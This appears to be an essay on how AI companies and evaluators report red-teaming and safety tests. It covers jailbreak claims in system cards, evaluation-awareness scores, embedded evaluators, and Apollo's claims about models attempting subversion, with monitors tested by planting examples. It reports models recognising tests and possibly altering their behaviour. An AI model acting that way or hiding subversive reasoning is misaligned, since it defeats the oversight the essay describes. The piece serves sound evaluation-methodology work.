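The two companies agree on harnesses. Anthropic's engineering guidance says that a test of an AI agent measures the harness and the model together, so a score reported without naming the harness is incomplete.

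Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described red teaming as "more art than science" and called for a standard process that would allow comparisons between models. By 2026 the company had automated some of its red teaming.

### What published results contain

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison between an automated attacker and people. In February 2026 the company set a public goal of building a system that could find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they find. The company said it would write a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It compared the system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and declared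 the goal complete on 6 October.

Announcing the goal and the test months in advance is a form of preregistration, which is still unusual in red teaming. The criterion is loose, though, because a judge has to decide whether ten minor findings are more substantial than one serious one. The number of findings also depends on both effort and skill, so a claim about relative ability would need to report both sides' budgets.

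Model names also need care, because two names can refer to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

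Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to assess the model's overall risk, while a test of the public safeguards has to use Fable. A reader who confused the two names might take a refusal by Fable as evidence that the model lacks an ability, or assume that any customer could get Mythos's results.

The executive summary of the same system card includes the sentence "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past a model's safeguards. Readers can't tell from that sentence alone who searched, for how long, or what would have counted as critical. Executive summaries have to be short and the details belong in the body of the card, but many people read only the summary, and the number of hours or attempts would fit in the same sentence.

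The card for Mythos 5.2 has a better entry, on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale that an AI judge used to score transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of "6 or higher means the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice", where the readouts are measurements of the model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that 43% of transcripts reached this level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Because the entry defines the threshold, another team could apply it to the same transcripts and check the percentage.

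A reader needs the number of transcripts to interpret the rise from 36% to 43%. With 100 independent transcripts for each model, the difference would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 for each, the margin would be about 4 points. Separately, cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers will find it hard to know how far to discount the card's other alignment results.

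System cards also combine several kinds of test. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the 5.2 card has separate sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards, attacks on agents, and METR's findings. Each test may have its own attacker and budget, so a general description of methods at the start of a card can't replace a record for each result.

The table gives a published example for each item in such a record, along with a question that the entry alone leaves open.

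| Item | Published entry | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | AISI's experts took six hours to find an attack that bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | How many people worked during those hours? |
| Repeats | METR runs each task six times | How much would the result vary with other tasks? |
| Attacker | CAISI and AISI red-teamers wrote new attacks for the 2025 hijacking experiment | How many people took part, and for how many hours? |
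| Stopping rule | Anthropic gives the dates of its bug bounties | Did the company fix the end date in advance? |
| Judge | The Mythos 5.2 card defines a ten-point scale and a threshold, as cheema reports | How often would people agree with the judge? |
| Logs | OpenAI gave METR and Apollo access to models' reasoning | What can readers without that access check? |
| Version | Anthropic distinguishes Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 by their safeguards | Have the filters changed since the test? |

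Each of these entries is useful, but they come from different tests. To check one result, a reader needs all seven items for that result.

### Scoring three reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the standard McCaslin had helped write. These reports were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two people scored the report separately, then all three authors discussed the disagreements. The companies could object before publication. Neither STREAM nor the study covered red teaming.

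Between them, the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the description of any single test met far fewer. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The best-described test met 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. No report gave an example question or a full account of the elicitation, or stated a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions.

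A small choice of test format can hide an improvement between models. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a single-answer format, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, only later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI had stated which format it used, readers could work out why the two results differed.

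Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the human scores for one test came from a harder version of it.

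Later documents contain some of what the three reports lacked. The GPT-5.5 card says how long AISI's red-teamers worked, and METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much its estimate depends on the treatment of cheating. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways in which its assessment could be wrong, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. This list is helpful, but it is weaker than stating in advance what result would overturn the conclusion. To find out how much reporting has improved overall, someone would have to score the new documents with the same rubric.

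### A check of 101,843 results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at public reporting on a much larger scale. They built a tool that combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs, and applied it to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The details they checked include the temperature and the prompt template.
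- Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of these details and the outsiders 16.6%.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is, because a setting mentioned only in the text of a long report may not reach the databases that the tool uses. Differences between organisations don't show that anyone made a mistake, since each may have used its own prompts or harness. But a reader can't tell which explanation is right if the settings are missing.

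The tool also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on part of a smaller set called MATH-500. The phrase "35% attack success" also leaves the exact test unclear, and the problem is more serious there.

Fixed benchmarks are the easier case, so their low rate of complete records gives little reason to expect better ones for adaptive searches. Reuel and colleagues also leave out decisions made before a test, such as commitments to a protocol, because published documents seldom record them. They expect preregistration to cover these decisions, so even a complete card for an adaptive search might not include the stopping rule.

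### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to a company's own records could fill many of these gaps. Outside evaluators have often had limited time, information and access to models, which can make their tests less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

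In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

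METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within agreed limits, METR will set its own priorities and revise its searches and elicitation experiments as it goes. Because this search is adaptive, METR's report will need the same details as a developer's report on its own search.

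Access during development also lets evaluators study versions that never become public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons that testing only the final version is not enough. A model may cause harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour.

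Outsiders can't access a company's unfinished models, and the company may not keep every version, so the evaluators' log may be the only way to check a finding later.

### Access in place of publication

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains the main argument for this arrangement. Anthropic wants the public to hold it to account, but some of the information behind its decisions would help malicious people, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to independent evaluators, who publish their conclusions and share supporting evidence.

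In adaptive tests, an embedded evaluator could compare the developer's log with the server's records and find missing attempts that publication can't reveal. The evaluator could also confirm the model version, read the original outputs and count the runs that the developer discarded.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title. Being allowed to look at records is different from having examined them. Suppose an evaluator can open all 100,000 transcripts of a model's internal use, reads 100 chosen at random, and finds no misbehaviour. The 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 3%, so as many as 3,000 transcripts could still contain it. Reading 3,000 transcripts and finding nothing would lower that bound to about 100 transcripts. In either case, the evaluator could truthfully report having full access and finding no problem.

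Apollo's proposal answers part of this objection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on the outcome. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer should be able to make. They all concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, in line with the developer's intentions:

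1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

Stating the claims first shows readers what the evaluators were looking for and makes it harder to present a narrow check as a general approval. The claims still need different kinds of evidence. A single verified attempt would refute the claim that subversion never happened in internal use, but no sample of clean transcripts could prove it. The strength of the claim about evaluations and red teaming depends on how hard the evaluators searched, so it needs to specify the search's budget, attacker and stopping rule.

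Evaluators can test detection more directly by planting known examples. If the developer's monitors caught all 50 planted examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share they miss would be about 6%, as long as real cases resemble the planted ones. A model trying to hide its reasoning might produce cases that look quite different.

Apollo Research is trying this approach at OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

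Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers then know that evidence is missing and can at least give the conclusion less weight.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with over 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access that senior staff have when assessing comparable risks, and for several evaluators who are free to explain where they disagree. Companies could remove information only to protect a short list of interests, such as privacy and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation and rules out payment that depends on the findings. Some signatories run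 organisations that carry out evaluations, so they have an interest in the outcome, though such conditions would also help readers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI instead provides some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make the models safer, but it wouldn't give the public much independent evidence.

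This kind of access can reasonably replace publishing working attacks and sensitive reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for publishing attempt counts, sample sizes and stopping rules, because readers need them to judge the evaluators' conclusions. The open letter's signatories likewise want embedded evaluation to complement greater public transparency and wider access for researchers.

### Why the gaps persist

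Companies and evaluators have given several reasons for limiting what they publish. Anthropic, in explaining its work with outside evaluators, cites commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse. Apollo Research says that some of its research could pose risks in the wrong hands, so it tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. In 2023 Anthropic described two difficulties specific to national security. Some red-teamers needed security clearances, which could prevent them from telling the developer everything they had found, and a model that produced legally controlled information could create legal problems for its testers.

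Time pressure is also documented, at least for outside evaluators and some pre-release tests. Earlier, in 2023, Anthropic reported that helping an outside organisation test its models had required full-time support and diverted staff from its own evaluations. In the same post, it said that one of its best engineers had needed a week to set up a single published test of social bias. Recording what testers did should take much less work than the testing itself. However, Reuel and colleagues point out that filling in new forms by hand duplicates work already done for system cards, and that people have not widely adopted such forms in the past.

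These reasons explain some omissions better than others. Concerns about misuse and secrecy, for example, seldom justify leaving out the number of attempts on each goal or the reason a search ended.

Other explanations are inferences with little direct evidence, and they could all be true at once. A company that reports how many attempts it took to break its model may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. System card writers may assume that readers want a conclusion and will skip the details. In some cases, the testers may never have recorded the details.

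The scoring of the 2025 reports provides some indirect evidence about why companies leave out details of their tests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Google's report included the margins of error but not the human experts' scores, and the other two did the reverse. If one company can safely publish a detail about a test, danger is unlikely to be the reason another omits it. Habit or oversight seems more likely, and a checklist could fix either.
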